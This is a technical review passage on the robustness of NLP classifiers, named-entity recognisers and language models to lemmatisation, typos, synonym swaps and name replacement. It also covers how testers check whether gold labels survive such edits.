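Most research on lemmatisation treats it as preprocessing, applied to both the training text and the test text. A simple classifier that counts words can then treat "car" and "cars" as the same word. The results are mixed. *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024) describes one earlier study in which lemmatisation improved sentiment classification of tweets, and another in which it lowered accuracy.

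In *To lemmatize or not to lemmatize*, Kutuzov and Kuzmenko (2019) trained ELMo models from scratch on lemmatised and unlemmatised text, then used them to identify the senses of ambiguous words. Lemmatising was unnecessary for English but gave small, consistent gains for Russian, where words have many more forms.

None of this predicts what happens when a program lemmatises only the test text. A model trained on ordinary English has not learned to handle text without word endings, so, as with stop words, part of any drop in accuracy may come from the mismatch between training and test text. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) left its texts unlemmatised partly because the text used to train large language models is not usually lemmatised, but it did not test whether lemmatising them would have made a difference.

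### Changing the form of a verb

Moradi and Samwald included two milder edits in their 2021 experiments. One switches a verb between singular and plural, as in "What do a barometer measure?" The other switches a verb between present and past tense, such as changing "are" to "were" in a question about why zero points in tennis are called love. The table shows BERT's scores with at most one edit per text.

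| Task | Unedited | Singular/plural | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 90.4 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.2 | 88.2 | 90.1 |
| Named-entity recognition | 92.6 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| Choosing an answer to a question | 91.6 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 82.5 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

On TREC, changing the tense lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.4 points, or about seven of the 500 questions, while inserting a single character lowered it by 13 points. However, BERT had the best result of the four models. RoBERTa lost 3.7 points on TREC and 5.4 on the film reviews when the tense changed.

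Moradi and Samwald did not check these texts by hand. They assumed the edits were safe for tasks that don't depend on tense or agreement, which is reasonable for TREC. If "Who is the Prime Minister of Canada?" becomes "Who was the Prime Minister of Canada?", the answer may change but is still a person. When the task is to choose an answer, the same edit could make the gold answer wrong.

The sentence-similarity task, where BERT's score fell most, has a subtler form of the same problem. Its gold labels are similarity ratings from 0 to 5. "A man is playing a trumpet" and "A man was playing a trumpet" are a little less alike than two identical sentences, so a model that lowers its rating after a change of tense may be right.

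### Searching for harmful inflections

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, looked for the word forms that most reduce a model's performance. They were concerned that language models might work poorly for people who speak English as a second language or speak a dialect such as African American Vernacular English, because these speakers often use different word endings from those of standard English.

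For each noun, verb and adjective in a text, the program Morpheus finds the lemma and generates the other inflected forms, usually fewer than five. It tries each form on the model, keeps the one that most increases the model's error and moves on to the next word. It stops once the model fails completely. If it reaches the end of the text without success, it tries again from the last word to the first.

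Morpheus only uses forms with the same part of speech as the original. If "duck" is a noun in the sentence, for example, it can become "ducks" but not "ducked". Without this rule, scores fell by roughly another 10% of their original value, but Tan and colleagues think this was probably because the edits had changed the meaning.

The tests used question answering, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. One edit produced "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and BERT's answer changed from "2018" to "no answer". The scores below measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. All four models answered the same questions, and every question had an answer in its passage. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT designed for finding spans of text.

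| Model | Trained on unanswerable questions too | Unedited | Random inflections | Searched inflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| SpanBERT | No | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
| BERT | Yes | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT | Yes | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |

The models that had learned to reply "no answer" lost far more, apparently because they gave that reply when a question contained grammatical errors. A classifier with a label such as "other" or "unclear" might have a similar weakness.

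Lemmatising involves no search, so the random inflections are a better guide to its effect than the inflections found by search. Random inflection changed every eligible word, yet two of the four models lost less than three points. Translation was much more fragile. Random inflections lowered one English-to-French model's score from 43.2 to 30.4, and those found by search lowered it to 20.6. Tan and colleagues did not test text classification.

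They also asked online workers whether 130 of the most harmful question edits kept the meaning. In 93% of the ratings, workers considered it at least "somewhat likely" that the edited text meant the same as the original. Among native speakers of American English, the figure was 84%. Counting only ratings above "somewhat likely" lowers these figures to 70% and 73% respectively, so a fair number of the model's failures may involve edits that didn't clearly keep the meaning.

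Unfamiliar word forms seem to explain much of the drop in score. Tan and colleagues trained SpanBERT further on questions with random inflections, favouring the forms Morpheus had chosen most often. After one pass through this data, a new Morpheus search lowered the model's score only from 86.8 to 82.8.

### Lemmatised text and recent models

Few studies have directly tested recent models on lemmatised input. In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) described the effect of changes in word form on large language models as "sparsely studied", and their own edits included no such changes. Two papers from 2026 come closest, but neither measures classifier accuracy.

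Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, wanted to shorten prompts without changing how a model responds to them. He edited 1,242 English prompts in various ways and gave the original and edited versions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. He then measured the similarity between the sentence embeddings of the two outputs, which can be at most 1.

| Edit to the prompt | Similarity of the outputs |
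|---|---|
| Only spacing and punctuation tidied | 0.972 |
| Words lemmatised | 0.921 |
| Articles and auxiliary verbs deleted | 0.907 |
| Stop words deleted, except negations and question words | 0.857 |
| Words replaced with shorter WordNet synonyms | 0.808 |

Lemmatising changed the outputs more than tidying the prompt did, but less than deleting stop words or replacing words with synonyms. A different output is not necessarily worse, especially when the prompt asks for a story. The program lemmatised the instructions as well as the text, which a test of a classifier should avoid. About 100 of the prompts were classification tasks, but Chokshi gives no separate result for lemmatising those.

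*A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) tested two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on fully lemmatised sentences in five languages. The models had to predict one hidden content word in each sentence. The sentences came with human-checked lemmas, so lemmatiser errors could not affect the results. The table shows accuracy in percent, before and after lemmatisation, on roughly 300 sentences per language.

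| Language | Words changed | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1% | 44.3 → 44.8 | 32.5 → 33.3 |
| English | 19% | 21.9 → 16.7 | 30.3 → 21.8 |
| German | 34% | 14.3 → 6.0 | 33.8 → 15.0 |
| Spanish | 35% | 25.1 → 14.3 | 33.8 → 18.1 |
| Russian | 56% | 27.6 → 11.9 | 29.3 → 12.6 |

These drops exaggerate the harm, because lemmatisation changed the correct answer as well as the sentence. In one example, the hidden word in a sentence about a scientist and some books was "analyzed", and after lemmatisation the expected answer became "analyze". The sentence still contained "yesterday", so a model that reasonably predicted "analyzed" would have been marked wrong. This problem doesn't arise in topic classification, where the labels stay the same.

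Lemmatising a text changes almost nothing in Chinese but more than half of the words in Russian, so a tester who compares classification results across languages needs to report the share of words changed in each.

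## Applying the edits to named-entity recognition

A text classifier gives one label to a whole text, so editing one word often leaves that label correct. A named-entity recogniser labels every word, and its gold answer is a set of entity spans. An edit can make a span wrong by changing one letter of a name or by moving the name one position in the sentence.

### One tag for each word

Datasets usually store entity spans by giving each word a tag. The first word of a name gets B (beginning), each later word of the name gets I (inside), and every other word gets O (outside). B and I tags also include the type of name. In the organisation name "Bank of England", for example, "Bank" gets B-ORG, and "of" and "England" each get I-ORG.

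The table shows three edits to the sentence "The Bank of England postponed talks in The Hague". The first "The" is not part of a name, while the second begins the name "The Hague".

| Edit | Text | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Bank of England postponed talks in The Hague | O, B-ORG, I-ORG, I-ORG, O, O, O, B-LOC, I-LOC |
| Typo | The Bank of England postpoend talks in The Hague | O, B-ORG, I-ORG, I-ORG, O, O, O, B-LOC, I-LOC |
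| Stop words deleted | Bank England postponed talks Hague | B-ORG, I-ORG, O, O, B-LOC |
| Synonym swap | The Bank of England put off talks in The Hague | O, B-ORG, I-ORG, I-ORG, O, O, O, O, B-LOC, I-LOC |

The typo leaves the number of words unchanged, so every word keeps its tag. Deleting the stop words removes four words and their tags. "Hague" would then have the tag I-LOC, which marks the continuation of a name, but the name's first word is gone, so the program has to change the tag to B-LOC. The synonym "put off" has two words, so it needs two O tags where "postponed" had one.

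If the program kept the original nine tags after the synonym swap, the location tags would cover "in The", and "Hague" would have no tag. A recogniser that correctly marked "The Hague" would be scored as wrong, and F1 would drop because of the misaligned tags rather than a mistake by the model.

The safest method is for the editing program to record which original word each new word came from, then copy the tags across. If one word of a name becomes several, the first keeps the original tag and the rest are tagged I. A tester who uses another program to rewrite the text has no such record and must find the names again. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, paraphrased about 500 English news sentences with a commercial tool. The tool sometimes changed the names, for example from "United States" to "U.S.", and they discarded the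 sentences whose tags they could not match automatically. The remaining 399 may be an easier test than the full 500, because the tool had probably altered the discarded names most.

### Edits that damage a name

Realigning the tags is not enough if the edit has changed what the words refer to.

| Edit | Original | Edited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-word deletion | "Bank of England" | "Bank England" | A reader can still recognise the name |
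| Lemmatisation | "United Nations" | "unite nation" | The words no longer look like a name |
| Synonym swap | "Standard Oil" | "Standard Petroleum" | The text names a different company |
| Replacement by a neighbouring key | "Lima rejected the offer" | "Lina rejected the offer" | A location becomes a person |
| Swapping | "Paris" | "Pairs" | The name becomes an ordinary word |
| Change of case | "talks with the US" | "talks with the us" | The name looks like a pronoun |

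"Standard Petroleum" is a bad synonym but a usable test, because the words still name an organisation and the tags are still correct. "Lina" differs from "Lima" by only one inner letter, but it makes the test unusable because the gold tag B-LOC is now wrong and a recogniser that tags the word as a person is correct. Looking up each edited word in a dictionary would catch "Pairs", but the tester also needs a list of names to catch "Lina", because ordinary dictionaries leave out most names.

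Lemmatisation changes "United Nations" only if the lemmatiser treats "United" as a verb and "Nations" as a common noun. A good part-of-speech tagger marks both words as parts of a proper name, which lemmatisation normally leaves unchanged.

### Protecting the names or editing them

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to leave every word tagged B or I unchanged. The edits then affect only the surrounding words, and the test measures whether a recogniser can still find an intact name in a noisy sentence. This keeps most tags correct, but not all. For example, deleting the stop words from "The ministers met in Jordan" leaves "ministers met Jordan", which reads as if they had met a person called Jordan.

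Editing the names tests whether a recogniser can still find them. This matters for a program that removes patients' names from medical records, because it must also remove misspelled names such as "Jonh Smith". But the tester then has to check more tags, especially for short names.

A recogniser may do well when names are edited and badly when the surrounding words are, or the reverse, so a tester should run the two tests separately. A program that picks words to edit at random mixes the two tests in proportions that depend on the dataset. In WikiANN, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in many languages, the English sentences average eight words, most of which belong to names, so most random typos damage a name. A thirty-word news sentence might contain only one name.

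Real misspellings also tend not to occur in names. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected 9,370 English typos from Wikipedia's edit history but found few misspelt names among them, so they had to use artificial keyboard typos to test entity recognition.

### One random edit per sentence

Moradi and Samwald picked words at random in their 2021 experiments, so they edited both names and the words around them. They used CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of Reuters news stories in which names are labelled as people, organisations, locations or miscellaneous. The table shows BERT's F1 with at most one edit per sentence, and how many points BERT lost from the same edit when classifying TREC questions by type.

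| Edit | F1 on names | Points lost | Points lost on TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | | |
| Character inserted | 83.6 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Word repeated | 83.1 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Word deleted | 81.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Letter case changed | 81.2 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Synonym swap | 74.1 | 18.5 | 24.7 |
| Common misspelling | 71.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| Word order changed | 70.7 | 21.9 | 15.9 |

Nine points is a large loss for one inserted character. The test set has 3,453 sentences with roughly 5,600 names, and about one word in six belongs to a name. If the characters had landed evenly, they would have damaged only about 600 names, and BERT's F1 would have fallen by nine or ten points if it had got every one of those wrong. Either BERT failed on nearly every damaged name, or typos in neighbouring words also made it mislabel intact ones. (The rule skips words of one or two letters, so somewhat more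 than a sixth of the typos probably fell on names.)

Repeating a word lowered BERT's score nine times as much on names as on questions, and some of that drop may come from how the repeated words were tagged. If "Bank of England" becomes "Bank Bank of England", copying the tag B-ORG to both copies makes the first "Bank" a separate organisation. A recogniser that marks all four words as one name then gets both names wrong. Changing the order of words raises a similar problem, because "of Bank England" has no obviously correct set of tags. Moradi and Samwald describe both edits without saying how they handled the tags, and they did not check these texts by hand.

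The hand-checked results for synonyms and deleted words are more trustworthy in this respect, but each is based on only 200 texts and could easily be off by two or three points either way.

The result for common misspellings is the hardest to accept. If lists of real misspellings contain few names, most of these edits must have changed other words, yet they lowered scores more than twice as much as inserted characters, which could change names. All four models scored between 70.8 and 71.8 on the misspelled text, although their scores on clean text ranged from 90.2 to 93.3. As with TREC, the program may have made more than one change per sentence or tested a harder selection of texts.

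### Heavier noise

Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, tested entity recognition on much noisier text. They assumed that a damaged word keeps its original tag, and that a reader can still work out the tag if no more than about 20% of the characters are wrong. This limit is reasonable for long words, but a single wrong letter in a four-letter name such as "Lima" exceeds it.

The researchers damaged CoNLL-2003 in three ways. The first imitated the errors of Tesseract, a program that turns scanned pages into text. The other two used misspellings from collections published by other researchers, replacing every word that had an entry. The table gives F1 for three recognisers, and for two of them after training on a mixture of clean and artificially damaged text. FLAIR is a language model that reads text character by character.

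| Recogniser | Clean | Scanning errors | Misspellings, first collection | Misspellings, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.9 | 68.2 | 65.7 | 85.1 |
| ELMo | 92.2 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 88.6 |
| FLAIR | 92.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 87.6 |
| BERT, trained on noise | 90.8 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 86.2 |
| FLAIR, trained on noise | 92.6 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 90.5 |

BERT lost 25 points with one list of misspellings and only 6 with the other, so the result depends heavily on the list. The two recognisers that take characters as input lost less than BERT to scanning errors, just as ELMo lost less than BERT to inserted letters on TREC.

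Training on artificial noise that did not imitate a scanner still recovered about half of the loss from scanning errors, with almost no effect on results for clean text. It also reduced errors on words that the scanning noise had left intact. Namysl and colleagues attribute those errors to damage in the surrounding words. This supports the idea that some of BERT's loss in the earlier experiment came from typos outside the names.

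Correcting the spelling first did not help, and it lowered accuracy on clean text. A likely reason is that a spelling checker changes unfamiliar names into ordinary words.

### Replacing whole names

A tester can also replace each name with another of the same type, which leaves the spelling and grammar intact. The tags are easy to realign because the start and end of the new name are known.

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) replaced names in OntoNotes, a large collection of English texts. Their program looked up each name in Wikidata, a public database, to find its narrow category. It then drew a replacement from the same category, so "Beijing" could become "Bari", another big city. For people, it combined first, middle and last names at random. In a second test, it kept the names and replaced other words with BERT's suggestions. The best of their six recognisers, built on RoBERTa,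 scored an F1 of 92.4 on the original texts, 87.2 with new context words, 63.4 with new names and 58.5 with both.

Lin and colleagues conclude that recognisers memorise names instead of using the context to work out what a word refers to. The results may exaggerate this, because the program searched for new names and context edits in different ways. It kept a new name only if the tested recognisers had failed to label it when it stood alone. It chose the context edits by their effect on the weakest recogniser, which made them an easier test for the other five. Failing to label a name without a sentence around it also doesn't mean much, since even a person could not say whether "Lina" alone is a film, a company or a woman.

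*What's in a Name?* (2020) shows how much the choice of replacement names can change a score. It replaced company names in a different task, deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, and tried up to 50 names from the Fortune 500 in each pair. BERT's F1 was 84.8 with the original names, 79.9 with the most harmful replacements and 90.0 with the most helpful.

Srinivasan and Vajjala replaced names without looking at a recogniser's output. On English CoNLL-2003, shuffling the names of each type around the test set lowered one recogniser's F1 from 0.91 to 0.87, and replacing them with names from a fake-name generator lowered it to 0.84. Changing up to three context words per sentence also lowered it to 0.84. Context therefore mattered at least as much as names in this experiment, which does not fit the conclusion that recognisers mostly memorise. However, the two studies used different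 datasets, and the shuffled names came from CoNLL-2003 itself, so some may have appeared in the recogniser's training data.

A name of the right type can still be wrong for its sentence. In one shuffled example, "spokesman Bala Naidoo told Reuters" became "spokesman Deborah Compagnoni told Watford". Watford is both a town and a football club. The gold tag is still "organisation", but spokesmen do not usually make statements to football clubs. In another example, "Major" replaced the surname "Nicol" at the start of a sentence, and a recogniser missed it. A reader might also take "Major" for a military rank at first.

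### Strict and span-only scoring

Recognisers can fail in two ways on an edited name, by marking the wrong words or by choosing the wrong type. Strict matching counts a name as correct only if both the span and the type are right. Span-only matching ignores the type. (The scoring software nervaluate calls it "exact", which is easy to confuse with "strict".)

Suppose the gold span is "Bank of England", an organisation. If a recogniser marks all three words as a location, it is right under span-only matching but wrong under strict matching. If it marks only "England" as a location, it is wrong under both. Each mistake lowers both precision and recall in a strict F1 score.

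Srinivasan and Vajjala compared the two scores on text with both shuffled names and changed context words. The German and Hindi results come from MultiCoNER, a dataset with six types of name instead of four.

| Test set | Strict, original | Strict, edited | Span-only, original | Span-only, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, all types | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| English, organisations | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
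| German, all types | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Hindi, all types | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

In English, strict F1 fell by nine percentage points and span-only F1 by three, so the recogniser usually still found the names but more often gave them the wrong type. Strict F1 fell most for organisations. Some of those errors are excusable, because many organisations, such as Watford, share a name with a place, and the edits had removed the words that distinguished the two. The edits would affect a program that hides every name, whatever its type, much less than the strict score suggests.

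German and Hindi did not show that pattern. Span-only F1 fell by eight points in German and twelve in Hindi, close to the strict F1 losses of twelve and fourteen, so those recognisers often failed to find the names at all. Language may not be the reason, because the dataset and the recogniser also differed from those used for English.

Even edits to the words around an entity can make its type uncertain. When "closes" became "begins" in "Indianapolis closes with games at Kansas City", one recogniser changed its label for "Indianapolis" from location to organisation. The gold tag is "location", but the sentence is about a sports team. Srinivasan and Vajjala concede that the original label is ambiguous and count the change as a sign of instability. That is fair in a test of consistency, but it is less fair to count the new answer as an error when calculating F1.

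### Language models that write out the names

The recognisers described so far tag every word. A large language model can instead write out the names it finds, so the tester must choose an output format. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) trained eight open-weight models on several formats. On unedited CoNLL-2003 text, the models averaged an F1 of 93.6 when they copied the sentence with brackets around the names, and some slightly outscored the best older recogniser in the comparison. They averaged 61.6 when they had to give the character positions where each name starts and ends.

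A robustness test that requires character positions would measure counting as much as recognition. It would also create extra work, because inserting one character shifts the position of every later name.

Another difficulty is that language models correct errors as they copy. *Rethinking Skill Extraction in the Job Market Domain using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models often fixed typos and spacing in the phrases they extracted, which then no longer matched the source. In *Enhancing Software-Related Information Extraction via Single-Choice Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2024), a model returned "jQuery" where the text had "jquery". If a tester changes "Marie Curie" to "Marie Cruie" and the model answers "Marie Curie", it has found the right person, but a search for that exact name in the edited text fails, so the score counts a useful answer as a miss.

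The usual remedy is to search for an approximate match. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), which extracted names from historical texts, allowed one wrong character for every five in the model's answer. That rule allows no errors in a four-letter name, so it would not match the answer "John" to "Jonh" in the text. *PersianAnonymizer* (2026) accepted any phrase at least 60% similar to the model's answer, and needed this for fewer than 5% of the names. A rule this loose can match the wrong name, since "Iran" and "Iraq" share three of their four letters. Testers should apply the same rule to both the original and the edited texts, or the matching itself will change the score.

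### Recent results

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested several large language models on recognising eight types of name in Wikipedia sentences. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and people checked them and relabelled the texts. The table shows the average change in a sentence's F1 score, in percentage points, for each kind of edit, based on roughly 100 sentences per kind. The averages include improvements as well as losses.

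| Edit | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 4.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Letter case | 0.9 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Synonym or related expression | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Names from other regions | 25.1 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 |

Changes of case affected all five large language models more than misspellings did, which makes sense because a capital letter is a strong clue to a name in English. BERT's figure was low, probably because the version tested ignored capitals.

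The largest changes came from replacing names and other cultural references with ones from regions such as Oceania or Central Asia. Most of these changes were improvements, because many of the unfamiliar names were easier for the models to recognise.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, were less stable than the other large language models on spelling and synonyms. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's score changed by at least eight points on every kind of edit, including small changes to linking words that should hardly matter for finding names.

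Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested smaller models on WikiANN text with keyboard typos. The table shows their results averaged over five languages, or fewer for models that did not support all five.

| Model | F1, clean | F1, with typos | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.2 | 86.3 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| XLM-R | 88.2 | 84.8 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| mT5, 13 billion parameters | 45.2 | 43.3 | 1.9 | 4.3% |
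| Falcon, 7 billion | 50.7 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 9.3% |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 58.1 | 49.8 | 8.3 | 14.3% |

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues conclude that mT5 is the most robust model because it lost the fewest points. But mT5 was so poor at finding names in clean text that it had few points to lose, and it lost as large a share of its clean score as mBERT did. BLOOM and Falcon did worse by either measure. The researchers suggest that models trained only to predict the next word are less suited to this task, though clean scores near 50 may also mean that these models had not learned the task properly.

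A newer comparison, *Mind the Gap* (2026), favours language models. It tested programs that find personal information, including names. On texts with typos, a Qwen language model reached an F1 of 0.869, against 0.659 for Presidio, a tool that relies partly on fixed patterns, and 0.522 for spaCy. The gap between the systems was wider for typos than for any other kind of difficult text tested, including run-on sentences and mixtures of languages. These scores are useful for choosing a system for messy text, but measuring how much the typos lowered them would require testing the same texts without typos.

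## Checking whether the label survived the edit

Almost every accuracy drop reported so far depends on the assumption that the gold labels were still correct after editing. If an edit changed the correct label, a model that changes its answer to match counts as wrong. Testers can check for this in four ways, each of which misses something different.

| Check | What the tester learns | What it misses |
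|---|---|---|
| People relabel the edited text | Which label the text has now | Changes of meaning that leave the label alone |
| People compare both versions | Whether the two seem equivalent | Texts that only make sense beside the original |
| A language model judges the pair | Whether the model finds them equivalent | The same texts, and any changes the model overlooks |
| A similarity score filters the pairs | How close the two texts' embeddings are | Small edits that reverse the meaning, such as deleting "not" |

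### Relabelling the edited text

In this check, people see only the edited text and label it, and the tester counts how often they choose the gold label. This is the most direct test of whether the label survived the edit, and it gives people the same information as the model.

A rater who sees the original text can use information from it to judge the edited version. For example, "first governor Alaska?" is ambiguous on its own, but a rater who has also seen "Who was the first governor of Alaska?" knows the answer is a person and may accept the edit. Seeing the original can also make raters too strict. They may reject a clumsy synonym even when it leaves a story's topic unchanged.

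Raters shouldn't see the gold label or the model's prediction. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected labels that a language model had proposed, then labelled texts without proposals. Labelling without proposals took about 50% longer, and agreement fell slightly. However, the higher agreement with proposals may only mean that both annotators were following the same ones.

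Raters also need a "can't tell" option. With two labels, someone who guesses at a ruined text will pick the gold label half the time, which makes the edit look safer than it is.

### Why unedited texts belong in the sample

People sometimes disagree with the gold label even on unedited text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people labelled texts as positive or negative. They gave the gold label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the texts with edits found by search. Without the figure for the originals, a reader might conclude that the edits had changed 28% of the labels.

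A rough correction is possible when there are two labels. Let h be the share of originals that people label correctly, o the share of edited texts to which they give the gold label, and s the share of edits that preserved the label. If people are as accurate on edited texts as on originals, and every label that changed became the opposite one, then

o = s × h + (1 − s) × (1 − h), so s = (o + h − 1) / (2h − 1).

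With these figures, s is about 0.78, so the edits changed about 22% of the labels. The correction is approximate because people probably label clumsily edited text less accurately.

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger relabelling study but reported no such control. They used twelve search programs to collect 1.5 million edits that changed the prediction of BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet. The edited texts came from three sentiment datasets and three datasets of online comments labelled for abuse.

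Online workers then rated 5,581 of the edited texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment or abusiveness, without seeing the originals. Five people rated each text, and the work cost about $3,200. The label counted as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of 3. One sentiment dataset also had a neutral label, which required a median of exactly 3. By this measure, 51% of the sentiment texts and 81% of the abusive comments kept their label.

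The two tasks differ partly because sentiment often depends on a single word. One program changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which reverses the label. An abusive comment often contains several insults. One such comment was still abusive after a program changed "moron" to "moon", because it also called people fools with no brains.

The results for individual programs suggest that the 51% is too low. The table gives the percentage of labels preserved for five of them.

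| Program | What it changes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 58 | 80 | 84 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | Inner letters of words | 61 | 50 | 78 |
| VIPER | Characters, for ones that look similar | 54 | 35 | 87 |
| TextFooler | Words, for neighbours in an embedding space | 43 | 41 | 74 |
| BAE | Words, for BERT's guesses | 31 | 45 | 79 |

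A few typos or similar-looking characters should rarely change the sentiment of a review that averages 231 words. The 80% for DeepWordBug is plausible, but the search by Pruthi and colleagues seemed to preserve only 50% of the labels, and VIPER only 35%. Each figure for long reviews covers at most 45 texts, but chance is unlikely to explain results this low. The workers may have skimmed the long reviews or rated many as neutral, and might have done the same with the originals.

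A smaller study that did include the original texts supports this explanation. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled 100 long film reviews before and after a search program edited them, and their accuracy was only 2% lower on the edited versions. That search program was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Other relabelling studies also found that edits found by search often change the label. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that, on financial news, one method kept the label in 59% of cases and another in 50%. It also says that published rates vary widely, mainly because there is no standard way to measure them.

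Edits written by hand can also change the label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words until a classifier changed its prediction. When other people labelled the edited texts, only 58% had kept their original sentiment. Someone other than the writer should therefore check handmade edits.

### Comparing both versions

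Comparing an edited text with its original is quicker than relabelling it and can reveal what went wrong. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to make this comparison. Each person first judged 30 texts, each with one to three edits that the researchers expected to be safe, namely character edits, repeated words, and changes to a verb's tense or number. On average, the participants found that 94% of these texts were understandable and had kept their meaning.

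This result supports the decision to leave typos unchecked in the main experiments. It may be slightly too favourable, because a participant who couldn't read a misspelt word could look at the original.

Each person then judged 20 texts with riskier edits, which were word deletion, synonyms, negation and reordering. They judged that 39% of these texts made sense and matched the gold label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

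The 39% can't be used as a survival rate for synonyms or deletions alone, because Moradi and Samwald don't report the four edits separately. Negation is also meant to change the meaning, so some of the new labels were expected. The result casts doubt on the reordering tests in their main experiments, because nobody had checked those texts.

For the deletions, synonyms and negations that annotators checked in the main experiments, Moradi and Samwald report how many texts the annotators read to get 200 usable ones. The table gives the share discarded, calculated from these counts, with at most one edit per text and with up to four.

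| Task | Deletion | Synonyms | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 10% → 54% | 16% → 35% | 15% → 25% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 16% → 56% | 10% → 31% | 31% → 38% |
| Named-entity recognition | 23% → 57% | 6% → 20% | 4% → 12% |
| Similarity of two sentences | 17% → 51% | 13% → 34% | 21% → 31% |
| Choosing an answer to a question | 9% → 43% | 7% → 30% | 32% → 37% |

A single deletion usually left a text usable, but four deletions made about half of the texts unusable. So a tester who checks labels only at the lowest severity can't assume that they survive at higher ones.

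The annotators discarded far fewer texts than the 49% that participants in the user study called meaningless. The severity of the edits may explain part of the difference, as may reordering, which the annotators didn't check. But these probably don't explain all of it. If the riskier texts in the study also had one to three edits, about 24% of those with deletions, synonyms or negations would be unusable at the annotators' rates. Even if every reordered text were unusable too, the total would be only about 43%, assuming equal numbers of each of the four kinds.

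The participants were therefore probably stricter than the annotators. If the participants were right, some of the 200 "usable" texts in each set were invalid, and the measured drops in accuracy for deletion and synonyms are too large.

Checking by hand was also slow. The annotators made as many as 17,000 checks across all tasks and severities, or about 285 hours of work at one minute per check.

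Long texts are hard to compare. The 2020 study of film reviews also asked people to rate the similarity of two identical texts, which shows how they score an unchanged pair. The researchers believe the length of the reviews made it harder to tell whether two versions were identical. The wording of the question also affects the ratings, as the dispute over synonym ratings showed.

### Asking a language model

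A language model can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but the tester needs to know how far to trust it. The usual method is to measure how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement can be misleading when most edits are safe. If two raters each accept 95% of edits at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

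*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a small Gemini model on judging whether two texts mean the same, using 150 examples. The model's kappa with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64, about the same as the 0.63 between the annotators. But a kappa of 0.63 also means that people often disagree on this judgement.

Two checks from 2026 came to very different conclusions about word-level edits.

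| | *Brittlebench* | perturber |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The gold answer still holds and no necessary information is missing | The two texts have the same meaning |
| Source texts | Questions from six benchmarks | Six short texts |
| Edits | Typos, deleted stop words, merged words, split words | 15 kinds, including synonyms and confusable words |
| Judge | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Judged safe | 99.8% | 74% |

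*Brittlebench* used GPT-5 to check 100 pairs of original and edited text for each combination of benchmark and edit. Only five of the 2,400 pairs failed. The causes included splitting words in a phrase such as "greater than", and deleting "of" or "to" where the word showed how two quantities were related.

The different criteria could explain much of the gap between the two results. Someone judging whether the meaning survived may reject a swap of "their" for "there", but the swap rarely changes the answer to a science question. The task also matters, because an exam question usually contains more information than a person needs to answer it, while a sentence with no question attached has no gold answer to preserve.

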